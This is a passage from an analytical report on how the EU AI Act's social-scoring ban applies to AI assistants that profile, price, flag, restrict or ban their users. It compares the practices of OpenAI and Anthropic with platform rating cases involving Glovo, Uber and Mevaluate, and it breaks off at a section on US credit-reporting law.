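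Suppose a shop sells laptops through the assistant and charges most people €449 but people with a certain label €479. If the label is "in debt" and comes from a remark about rent, the data has moved into an unrelated setting, and the extra €30 is worse treatment. This closely matches the Commission's example of the bank data. If the label is "rarely compares prices" and comes from earlier purchases in the same shop, the data and the price belong to the same setting. The first kind of forbidden treatment then doesn't apply, but the shop has to defend the extra €30 as justified and proportionate.

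A price of €479 with €30 off for everyone without the label would come to the same thing.

### One illness, four uses

In September the decorator asks her assistant to help plan a week's work, and mentions that she has rheumatoid arthritis and that her hands are stiff in the mornings. The assistant stores the remark and gives her the label "chronic illness". The four uses below are invented examples.

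The first is a gentler answer. In October she asks for another work plan, and the assistant puts the ceilings in the afternoon. It is using information about her health to plan her work, but she connected the two herself in September, and the plan is better for it. The use would become doubtful if the assistant began to interfere, for example by talking her out of bidding for a large contract that it would encourage other decorators to pursue. She would then lose work because of her illness, even though her question did not mention it.

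In November she asks for paint rollers, and the assistant, knowing she has arthritis, suggests one with a thick, soft handle. This uses health data to recommend a purchase, but the connection between arthritis and the handle is obvious. She loses nothing as long as ordinary rollers stay on the list. But if the assistant shows only the special ones at twice the price, the company can justify recommending them but not leaving out the alternatives. The verdict would probably depend more on whether the treatment was proportionate than on whether the data had moved into an unrelated setting.

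She sees an ad for a joint supplement while looking up train times. Her hands have nothing to do with the train, so the data has moved into an unrelated setting. In Belgium, OpenAI's current rules should prevent this, because they bar the ad system from using past chats there. Elsewhere it would depend on the user's settings and on how OpenAI treats health memories when selecting ads. The scoring ban also requires that she be treated worse, and one unwanted ad is a weak example of that. A stream of ads for useless cures, aimed at people with the label, would be a much stronger one. Either way, using health data without explicit consent would already be a problem under the GDPR.

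The insurance quote is the most serious case. An insurer selling van cover through the assistant quotes her account €62 a month and an identical account without the label €54. She mentioned her hands to plan a week's painting, and now pays €96 a year more for cover. Unless the insurer can show why arthritis matters to this cover, this looks like forbidden treatment in an unrelated setting. If it does matter, the insurer can ask about it on its own form, where she would know how her answer would be used.

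Income protection insurance, which pays out when someone is too ill to work, is harder to judge. Her health is plainly relevant to the price, so the insurer can point to an apparent connection. But the Commission also expects companies to show that they collected the data lawfully, and she gave hers to an assistant for a work plan. A quote based on the label would very likely break data protection law, but the argument that the setting is unrelated would be weaker than for the van.

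## Deciding whether warnings, limits and bans are proportionate

The decorator asked the assistant how to get past the lock on a phone, and the company uses the resulting misuse flag to decide how the same assistant treats her. The rule on unrelated settings doesn't protect her, because the flag is used in the setting it came from. But Article 5(1)(c) also forbids worse treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to people's social behaviour "or its gravity", wherever the data came from. An assessor therefore has to compare how the company treated her with what she did, which is hard because the company may be wrong about what she did.

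### What the Commission weighs

In paragraph 167 of its Guidelines, the European Commission weighs the severity of the treatment, including any interference with fundamental rights, against the gravity of the behaviour. The assessor must also consider the treatment's aim and the general principle of proportionality in EU law. Under that principle, a measure needs a legitimate aim, and courts usually ask whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is still excessive.

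The Commission's examples of prohibited social scoring are extreme. In one, a public agency scores families and takes children away from parents who have occasionally missed doctors' appointments or received traffic fines. In the child benefit case, families that the software labels as fraudsters lose the benefit, must repay what they received and no longer qualify for standard debt collection arrangements. No assistant provider does anything like this to its users, so these cases give little help in judging whether a warning or a closed account is proportionate.

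The lawful examples in paragraph 177 are more useful. They include safety profiling by platforms and checks for financial fraud. Fraud checks must use relevant data, such as transactions and past history, and their consequences must be proportionate to the fraudulent behaviour. An assistant that limits a few risky functions but leaves the ordinary service unchanged also resembles the online shop that offers faster returns to reliable customers.

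The Commission measures the consequences of safety profiling against "the user's misbehaviour". For wrongly flagged users, who have not misbehaved, it is more sensible to ask whether the company's rules for acting on a flag are reasonable, given how often flags are wrong and how easily people can get mistakes corrected, than to apply this wording literally. A literal reading would make any penalty for these users disproportionate. Because every detector makes mistakes, almost every safety system would then be unlawful, yet the Commission plainly means to allow safety profiling. The Commission doesn't mention error rates, but on the first reading they are part of the legal question. A company that leaves a ban in place after learning that it was a mistake could not defend it on the ground that all detectors make mistakes.

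### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. They also consider patterns of behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone can look worse next to others. Reviewing behaviour over time is a reasonable way to find danger, but it also means that the process evaluates a person over a period, which is a condition for the scoring ban to apply.

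Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as versions of Claude that it has prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations during a conversation. The table compares what can follow detection at OpenAI and Anthropic. It draws on OpenAI's help page on warnings, suspensions and closures and its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, and on Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

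| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | A usual response to problematic content | Not in itself a sign of a violation |
| Warning | Further violations may lead to restrictions or closure | Sent when the company believes prompts break its rules |
| Temporary or partial limit | Temporary suspension | Slower or limited access, or suspension |
| Closure | Serious violations, or repeated ones after a warning | Repeated violations, an unsupported location, a breach of the terms |
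| Appeal | Link in the notice, or a form | Form that opens after logging in to the banned account |

Neither company promises to take these steps in order. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on assisting violence and, when it finds an offence that merits a ban, aims to revoke access immediately, including through the person's other accounts. Skipping the warning can be proportionate if the offence is serious and the evidence is good. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, slow down, suspend or terminate "if we suspect that you may have violated" its policy. Suspicion is a low threshold for termination, and the policy doesn't link the severity of the measure to the strength of the suspicion. An assessor would need Anthropic's internal rules to see whether its staff make that link.

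Anthropic's statement that a blocked answer doesn't by itself indicate a violation is helpful because it separates judging a message from judging a person. The same policy forbids bypassing security controls without authorization but permits security work on systems the user owns. So whether the decorator broke the rule depends on whose phone it was, which her question alone doesn't show.

### How many flagged users did anything wrong

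As an invented example, suppose a service has a million users and 1 in 1,000 misuses it, a share called the base rate. A detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A human reviewer then confirms 90% of the correct flags and, by mistake, 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Misusers | Other users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
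| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 810 | about 200 | about 80% |

The detector classes about 99% of users correctly, yet only about 8% of the 10,890 people it flags have done anything wrong. The 1% error applies to a group 999 times as large as the group of misusers, so the false flags swamp the true ones. In general, the share of flagged people who are misusers is

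(base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × share wrongly flagged)

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 1 in 100 users were misusers, about 48% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A company therefore can't judge how reliable its flags are from test results alone, because a test set with equal numbers of good and bad conversations has a base rate of 50%.

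Review improves the result mainly because the reviewer rejects 98% of the false flags. At five minutes per case, reviewing 10,890 cases would take about 900 hours. A hurried reviewer who saw only the flagged message and a risk score might agree with the software more often. If the reviewer confirmed 10% of the false flags instead of 2%, only about 45% of the confirmed cases would be right, and nearly a thousand innocent people would face a penalty.

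A second flag may not be a good substitute for review, because the detector's errors are probably not independent. If they were, 89% of the people with two flags would be misusers. But a nurse who asks about lethal doses, or a novelist who writes about kidnapping, will set off the same detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so "repeated violations" may be the same error recorded several times.

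Companies don't publish enough to repeat this calculation for real accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported that between July and December 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 4% of the 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). These rates are weak evidence of how many bans were wrong, because only one banned account in 28 led to an appeal in late 2025. Many of the others may have belonged to spammers or people in unsupported countries with no grounds for appeal, but some wrongly banned users presumably switched to another assistant.

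The number of bans fell from 1.1 million in late 2024 to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, then more than doubled. Changes in misuse or in detection could explain this. To estimate how many bans were mistaken, a company would need fresh reviewers to re-examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

### Graded steps, reasons, expiry and appeal

In the example, there are about eleven innocent people for every misuser before review, so the company must be able to defend imposing any measure at that stage on all twelve. It could easily defend blocking the answer, asking the user a question, or showing the conversation to a reviewer under strict confidentiality, but not closing the account. After review, there are about four misusers for every innocent person, and closing accounts becomes defensible for serious misuse, provided innocent people can get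 theirs back.

A company has to judge how serious any misuse was separately from how sure it is that the misuse happened. Even if it is sure that someone tried to trick the assistant into swearing, a permanent ban would be excessive. The limit should also fit the behaviour. If the decorator's flag concerns locks, the assistant can reasonably be careful about locks for a while. Refusing to help with her invoices would not improve safety, so it would be hard to see as anything but punishment.

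Giving reasons matters because often only the affected person knows the facts that would clear them. The decorator can explain that the phone was hers only if the notice tells her which conversation led to the action against her. OpenAI includes the reason in its notices. A company that fears detailed reasons would help misusers avoid detection can name the conversation and the rule without describing how its software found the conversation. The Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to give reasons for many restrictions, but Anthropic reports that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under that law.

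Anthropic's policy also forbids its customers from using its models to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". That is a sensible minimum, but the AI Act is stricter, because notice or consent does not make a prohibited score lawful.

The expiry of warnings gets the least attention. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's page on warnings gives a date after which a warning stops counting, even though a user who breaks the rules again may lose the account. If the company in the example wrongly confirmed flags on 200 people each year and never removed any, 1,000 innocent people would be flagged after five years. A flag for sharing images of child abuse may deserve to stay, but one for a single ambiguous question should lapse within months. The software must then stop using the flag, not just hide it from the user.

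An appeal should go to a new reviewer who can consider what the user adds. It should also be decided quickly, because the decorator may need her quotes and customer lists this week. Anthropic warned that its replies were taking longer than normal, but it reduces the damage by letting banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, although the violation may restrict what they can export. Someone who earns a living through an account loses far more when it closes, which is why courts have looked closely at the deactivation of platform drivers.

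The effects of a warning, limit or ban should normally stay within the service. If the decorator is wrongly banned, she loses access to one assistant and can use another. If the provider passes the flag to a letting agency, the same mistake can lead the agency to refuse her a flat, and the agency may never learn that she successfully appealed to the provider.

### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies teen protections. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses the account and the account's age. An earlier OpenAI post, *Our approach to age prediction*, also lists the user's stated age. The estimate can change, so an adult may later be moved to the teen version.

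Assigning users to the teen version classifies them from their behaviour over time. It can lead to worse treatment because the teen version reduces sensitive content and limits some features, although it also has no ads, which an adult might prefer. The user has done nothing wrong, and the company doesn't claim otherwise, so the treatment can't be weighed against any misbehaviour. The relevant word in Article 5(1)(c) is therefore "unjustified". Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and the measure is mild because the account stays active, the user receives an email, and an adult can have the protections removed.

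Adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode have to verify their age to remove its limits. Depending on the country, OpenAI's partner Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes adults in teen mode who object to handing over more personal information because software has misjudged them. Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI does not receive them, which reduces the intrusion. A person who refuses can keep using ChatGPT with fewer functions, and can object to the use of data for age prediction. On balance this looks proportionate, at least while verification works. The argument is much weaker for a wrongly classified adult whose account can't currently verify, a limitation OpenAI's page mentions.

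### Restricting capabilities to verified users

In some areas, such as computer security, the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic applies real-time safeguards in these areas and lets professionals apply for adjusted access through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. The default limits apply to everyone, so they don't depend on a score. Approved users do get more access than others, but there is a reason for it, and everyone else keeps the ordinary assistant.

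That defence depends on the ordinary assistant remaining available. Anthropic may also ask users to prove their identity as part of routine integrity checks, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, and it does not accept digital IDs or temporary paper documents. Someone who has only a temporary paper, as many asylum seekers do, could fail the check without having done anything wrong. It may be tolerable for them to lose help with advanced security work for that reason, but losing the whole service would be much harder to justify. If no score is involved, that loss might be a matter for discrimination law rather than the scoring ban.

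### Abuse of the assistant itself

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain allowed. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly through a tool, first given to some models in August 2025, that lets Claude end a conversation as a last resort. Claude does not use the tool if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

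The ban on social scoring could in principle apply to Anthropic's rule against sustained, needless abuse of AI models, because enforcing a rule about repeated behaviour may require judging a person's conduct over time. The gravity of that conduct is hard to weigh. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the rule to the company's study of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. If they have none, cruelty to Claude injures nobody in the conversation. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports a backlash over user control and treating software like a person.

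A court could avoid that argument, because a company may have a legitimate aim in setting standards of conduct for its own product even if nobody knows whether the product can suffer. But the more doubtful the injury, the milder the response should be. Ending the conversation seems proportionate. Anthropic's general list of sanctions would also allow it to close the account, but that seems excessive for breaking this rule alone, except perhaps after clear warnings. Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so an assessor should ask for them, and should also ask whether an ended conversation is recorded on the account.

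### Weak signals and reports to the police

The safety case for acting on weak signals is serious because some harms cannot be undone, a provider may see preparations that nobody else can see, and a plan may show only as a series of remarks that each look harmless. If stopping one attack outweighs the inconvenience of a few thousand blocked answers, the provider doesn't need to be right most of the time. Even a flag that is right once in a thousand times could justify withholding an answer that might help with weapons of mass destruction.

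Missed cases are common too, and a system can miss the people it was built for even while it annoys thousands of others. In tests it published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert reached the parents. In the calculation above, the detector and the reviewer together miss 190 of the 1,000 misusers.

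The argument for acting early is much weaker for measures that affect a person outside the service, and reports to the police are the hardest case. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned an account over activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), the ban had not kept the killer off ChatGPT because they had a second account.

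Geist (2026) recounts in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that OpenAI had concluded the account's activity did not meet its standard for a police report, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI has since loosened the standard, so a report no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it would now refer the same account to the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits claim OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

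In hindsight, reporting that account was clearly the better choice. But a rule has to cover all the accounts that looked similar at the time, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there were. Suppose 10 of the million users are planning an attack. The same detector and reviewer would correctly identify eight of them, but would also wrongly identify about 200 innocent people. Armed police would then visit about 25 innocent people for each real planner, and an appeal to the provider could not undo those visits.

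A second reviewer as good as the first would raise the share to about 65%, but only if the two made independent mistakes, which is unlikely when both read the same conversation. Police can find out things a reviewer can't, such as whether the person owns a gun, which is a good reason to report some cases before anyone is sure. But it doesn't justify reporting someone because of a score alone, or handing over years of chats when one conversation explains the concern.

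No rule sets out what AI companies must do once they detect alarming behaviour, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. The South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) describes the resulting dilemma in a column on the case. A provider may be accused of negligence if it stays silent and of violating privacy if it reports, and it may face more liability for looking for danger than for never looking. Jung advises companies to settle in advance who decides and how to judge whether a threat is specific, has an identifiable target and could happen soon. The company should then keep an unalterable record of its grounds for each decision. That record would also help under Article 5(1)(c), because the company would have to show a regulator why it treated a person as it did.

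## What platform reputation systems show about ratings and exclusion

Online platforms rated people long before assistants kept misuse flags on them, and platforms now use some of those ratings to decide who may work, rent or travel. Economists have studied the effects of these ratings for more than twenty years. European courts and regulators have ruled on several of the rating systems, mostly under data protection law.

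### From buyer feedback to lost accounts

eBay introduced feedback in 1996 so that strangers could decide whether to trust each other. After a sale, buyer and seller could each give the other a positive, neutral or negative mark. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined sales from 1999 and found that about half of buyers left feedback, of which 99.1% was positive.

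eBay's ratings probably overstated how satisfied buyers were. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2008) estimated that only about four in five were satisfied, treating silence as evidence because disappointed traders were less likely to leave feedback. One reason buyers kept quiet was that sellers could retaliate with a negative mark, which eBay stopped allowing in 2008. Airbnb has addressed the same problem since 2014 by hiding each review until both sides have written one or 14 days have passed.

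Ratings can be inflated for other reasons too. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* (2015), Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars, while hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. Guests may be reluctant to hurt a host they have met.

Rating inflation does more damage once a platform sets a pass mark. According to leaked documents that Business Insider published in 2015, Uber drivers risked losing their accounts if their average fell below 4.6 out of 5. A driver who gets five stars from six in ten passengers and four stars from the rest averages exactly 4.6, which is at the limit even though no passenger was dissatisfied. In 2019 Uber began removing low-rated passengers as well, starting in the United States and Canada.

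Ratings also reflect customers' prejudices. In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (2025), Botelho, Jun and colleagues studied a home services platform where ratings affected pay. Under a five-star scale, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work. The gap disappeared after the platform switched to thumbs up or down, which gave customers less room to express mild prejudice. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2017), Rosenblat and colleagues argued that a company barred from dismissing drivers because of their race can have the same effect by acting on passengers' ratings.

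### When a user rating becomes an AI score

Under paragraph 174 of the European Commission's Guidelines, ordinary user ratings, such as passengers rating a driver or guests rating a host, fall outside the social scoring ban. These ratings assess the quality of a service, and the total is a "mere aggregation of individual human scores" that doesn't necessarily involve AI. The exclusion doesn't apply when an AI system combines the ratings with other information and analyses the result to evaluate or classify people.

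This distinction depends on how a platform produces the score and has little to do with the harm. A driver who loses an account over a plain average of 4.5 is as badly off as one who loses it because an AI model classed them as unreliable, but the first driver has to rely on data protection or employment law.

Combining data also doesn't by itself make a score prohibited, because the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. A formula whose weights people fix in advance may not count as AI. Airbnb, by contrast, owns a patent on software that would judge a person's trustworthiness from sources such as social media and public records. Owning the patent doesn't prove that Airbnb uses the software, but the exclusion for user ratings clearly wouldn't cover such a score.

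### Delivery riders in Italy

The "excellence score" of the delivery company Glovo falls between a plain average and an AI judgement. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), an order by the Italian data protection authority against Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, describes the calculation. The score ran from 0 to 5 and covered the rider's last 28 days of using the platform, with recent days counting more. It had four components, whose weights varied by city. These were the weights in Florence:

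| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | 33% |
| Work in the busiest hours | 17% |
| Booked shifts the rider missed | 5% |

Foodinho then stretched each component to fit the range of riders' values in the city. If the lowest value was 4 and the highest 5, the software spread the values between them over the whole scale from 0 to 5. A rider with a customer rating of 4.2 would get 1. An otherwise identical rider with a perfect 5 would keep 5 and end up 0.33 × 4, or about 1.3 points, ahead overall, before the software stretched the total as well. The method makes inflated ratings useful to the company again, because it separates riders whom customers rated almost the same. But it also always puts somebody at the bottom, however good the riders are.

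Foodinho riders with better scores had priority in booking shifts, according to *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, which describes a 2021 order by Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority. The authority fined the company €2.6 million and found that riders lacked adequate means to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. It also told Foodinho to guard against discriminatory use of customer feedback, and to check again whenever it changed how feedback affected the score. The same year, the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over its opaque algorithms for orders and shifts, as the legal news site JD Supra reported.

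A rider's death in Florence in October 2022 led to the second Foodinho investigation. After he died, an employee disabled his account to keep others from using it, and the system then sent him a deactivation message by mistake. The authority found that the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861 during 2022. Many blocks had routine causes, such as expired documents or undeposited cash. The software listed "bad rating" as a possible reason, but Foodinho said it didn't use this reason in Italy and had asked its parent company to switch it off.

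Riders could see their thumbs up and thumbs down but could not connect any of them to an order or customer. They could therefore object only in general terms, which did little to help a rider who was late because the restaurant was late. The authority fined Foodinho €5 million this time, according to *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), a record kept by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

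Missed shifts can also be a misleading measure, even though they seem more objective than customer opinion. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Deliveroo probably counted absences accurately, but it treated every one as a sign of unreliability.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. One dispute concerned four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, so the outcome depended on whether Uber's staff had really taken part in the decisions to remove them.

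Uber said that its software only detected signs of fraud and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers, giving little weight to Uber's internal procedure. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The fourth driver had been interviewed before deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

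The other cases were about access to information. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola used for its drivers. Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets, but the court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. According to Metikoš's commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their general weighting, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally decides, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020.

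Because Uber was slow to comply, the court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and closed them permanently if the reviews stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, also worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has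 stopped the practice but appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The low reviews in the Dutch case resemble what paragraph 174 of the Guidelines excludes from the AI Act's social scoring ban. If Uber only averaged passengers' stars, the ban would not apply to that part of the case, but the reviews still contributed to one of the largest GDPR fines so far.

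### The Mevaluate rating

Unlike driver and rider scores, which cover one line of work, the rating proposed by the Italian organisation Mevaluate was meant to cover a person's whole reputation. *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes how it worked. Members uploaded documents such as criminal record and tax certificates, awards and references. Consultants checked them, and an algorithm produced three letters, for criminal, tax and civil matters, and two numbers, one for education and the other for work and civic commitment. The best rating was A-A-A-100-100 and the worst was Z-Z-Z-0-0. Members could also submit unfavourable profiles of other people.

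The founders presented the system as a remedy for fake reputations, with an impartial and measurable rating, according to Garante Privacy's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016). The Italian authority rejected it in that 2016 decision, partly because it doubted that people could consent freely to profiling that threatened their dignity. Then the case went through the courts:

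- In 2018 a court in Rome largely overturned the decision, because it considered members' consent sufficient. The prohibition remained for profiles of people who had not joined.
- In May 2021 Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, held that consent is valid only if people can find out the algorithm's "executive scheme" and the elements it considers.
- In June 2022 the Rome court found Mevaluate's explanation inadequate, because members could learn which factors counted for more or less but not how the system reached a result.
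- In October 2023 the Court of Cassation quashed that judgment. An explanation in ordinary language was enough, even if nobody could translate it into mathematics (QuotidianoPiù (2023)).

QuotidianoPiù reports that the court sent the case back in its last ruling, but Galli and Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, describe that ruling as settling the dispute.

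The courts mainly asked whether members understood what they had agreed to. Their understanding matters much less under Article 5(1)(c), because consent does not make a prohibited score lawful. Mevaluate could argue that its algorithm is a fixed calculation and not AI, which might be a good defence, depending on the design.

### What the Platform Work Directive forbids

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to regulate work through apps, including work by people who are genuinely self-employed. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or on private conversations. Platforms also may not collect data while a worker isn't working, predict whether workers will organise, or infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health or trade union membership.

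Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Workers also have a right to information about the automated systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for national laws (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists with the other three. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.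 Until their governments act, workers there generally can't invoke the directive against a private platform, though they still have their GDPR rights.

Simet and Bacciarelli support requiring human decisions with a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. People who had lost an account may have been more likely to respond, so the first figure could be too high. Drivers in other countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings.

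### Sesame Credit and China's local schemes

China, the country most people associate with social scoring, has a social credit system made up of company records, official blacklists and local experiments, with no single national score for its citizens. Much of the system concerns whether businesses obey regulations, as Brussee (2022) explains in *China's Social Credit Score – Untangling Myth from Reality*.

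Sesame Credit is a private scoring product that Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched in 2015 for users who opted in. It scored them from 350 to 950, based on their credit history, ability to pay, personal details, behaviour and social connections. Users with high scores could hire bicycles or book hotels without a deposit, and some got easier visa applications for countries such as Luxembourg. China's central bank did not license the company to run consumer credit reporting on its own. In 2018 it instead licensed a joint venture partly owned by Sesame Credit.

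Rewards can also fall under the European ban, and some of these perks are easier to defend than others. A record of returning hired goods is relevant to whether someone should pay a deposit on a bicycle, but shopping habits and friendships have much less to do with a visa.

Penalties carried over from one setting to another mainly through a separate list that China's courts keep of people who fail to comply with judgments. By the end of 2018, authorities had blocked people on blacklists from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times. Sesame Credit also lowered the scores of people on the courts' list, so a court debt could affect a hotel deposit. But the list records a legal finding and doesn't rate character, so it needs no AI and might fall outside Article 5(1)(c).

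Local governments came closest to giving citizens a general rating. The city of Rongcheng gave each adult resident 1,000 points and sorted people into grades from AAA to D. A traffic fine took off five points, and good grades brought benefits such as heating discounts. Suzhou introduced a "civility code" in September 2020 and abandoned it within days after public criticism. A central government spokesperson had already said in 2019 that cities could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishment. Most of these schemes were small and many residents ignored them, so they are better evidence of what officials wanted to try than of how a working national system would affect people.

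### What an assistant provider should copy, and avoid

A provider that rates its users should use each rating only in the service where the user earned it. Sesame Credit and Mevaluate were both attractive and risky because one result could serve many purposes. This limit can apply within a single company. If the decorator's provider also runs a payment service, her flag for asking about a phone lock shouldn't affect what she can buy there. The Platform Work Directive lets workers take their ratings to another platform, but the worker decides whether to move them.

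Users should be able to see their rating and the events behind it. Glovo's riders could see their thumbs down but not which deliveries had earned them, so they had little basis for a challenge. The Amsterdam rulings support a notice that names the conversation and the rule and also discloses the main factors and their rough weight.

If a flag could lead to the decorator losing her account, somebody should ask her about it first and let her contest it. In the Amsterdam case, an interview made the human involvement plausible, but the agreement of two employees did not.

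Glovo's 28-day window is worth copying for minor matters, because a bad month stops counting without anyone having to ask. But Glovo kept riders' data for up to ten years, which is a poor model. A provider should also avoid copying the stretched scale, because if it restricts the riskiest 1% of accounts each month, it will do so even when nobody has done anything wrong.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because drivers and hosts are rated by the people they serve, while an assistant's users are mostly rated by the company. This avoids retaliation and ratings inflated out of politeness, so the eBay and Airbnb studies are of little use for understanding misuse flags. But a single classifier tends to repeat its own mistakes, while hundreds of passengers at least have separate opinions, even if some share a prejudice. Paragraph 174 does not protect the provider either, because an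 AI system's judgement of a user is not an average of human ratings.

Uber's and Ola's fraud scores are a closer match, since each company's own software produced the scores and the company acted on them. But the drivers lost income, which made it easy to show a significant effect under the GDPR, while someone who used an assistant for recipes would struggle to show one. The decorator has a better case because her quotes and customer lists are in the account, but the Platform Work Directive would not help her, since she is the assistant's customer and does not work through it.

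## When a lender, employer or landlord relies on the assessment

A driver's star rating mostly matters within one app, but companies buy credit scores to act on someone else's judgement of a person they have never met. Congress regulated this trade in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The FCRA applies to both a clerk's typed notes and a neural network's output if a company supplies them for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or similar matters. In Europe, the GDPR and the AI Act cover many of the same cases. US and European law differ most on what a company may do with its own information about a customer.

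### Why Congress passed the Act

The law student Cristina Pullen recounts that American agencies were already selling reports on people's trustworthiness in the 1800s, drawing much of the material from town gossip. The trade had changed little by 1969, when Senator William Proxmire introduced the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He described a company whose files on 45 million people covered their drinking, marital quarrels and affairs, based mostly on what neighbours said. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action filed in January 2026, sets out this history.

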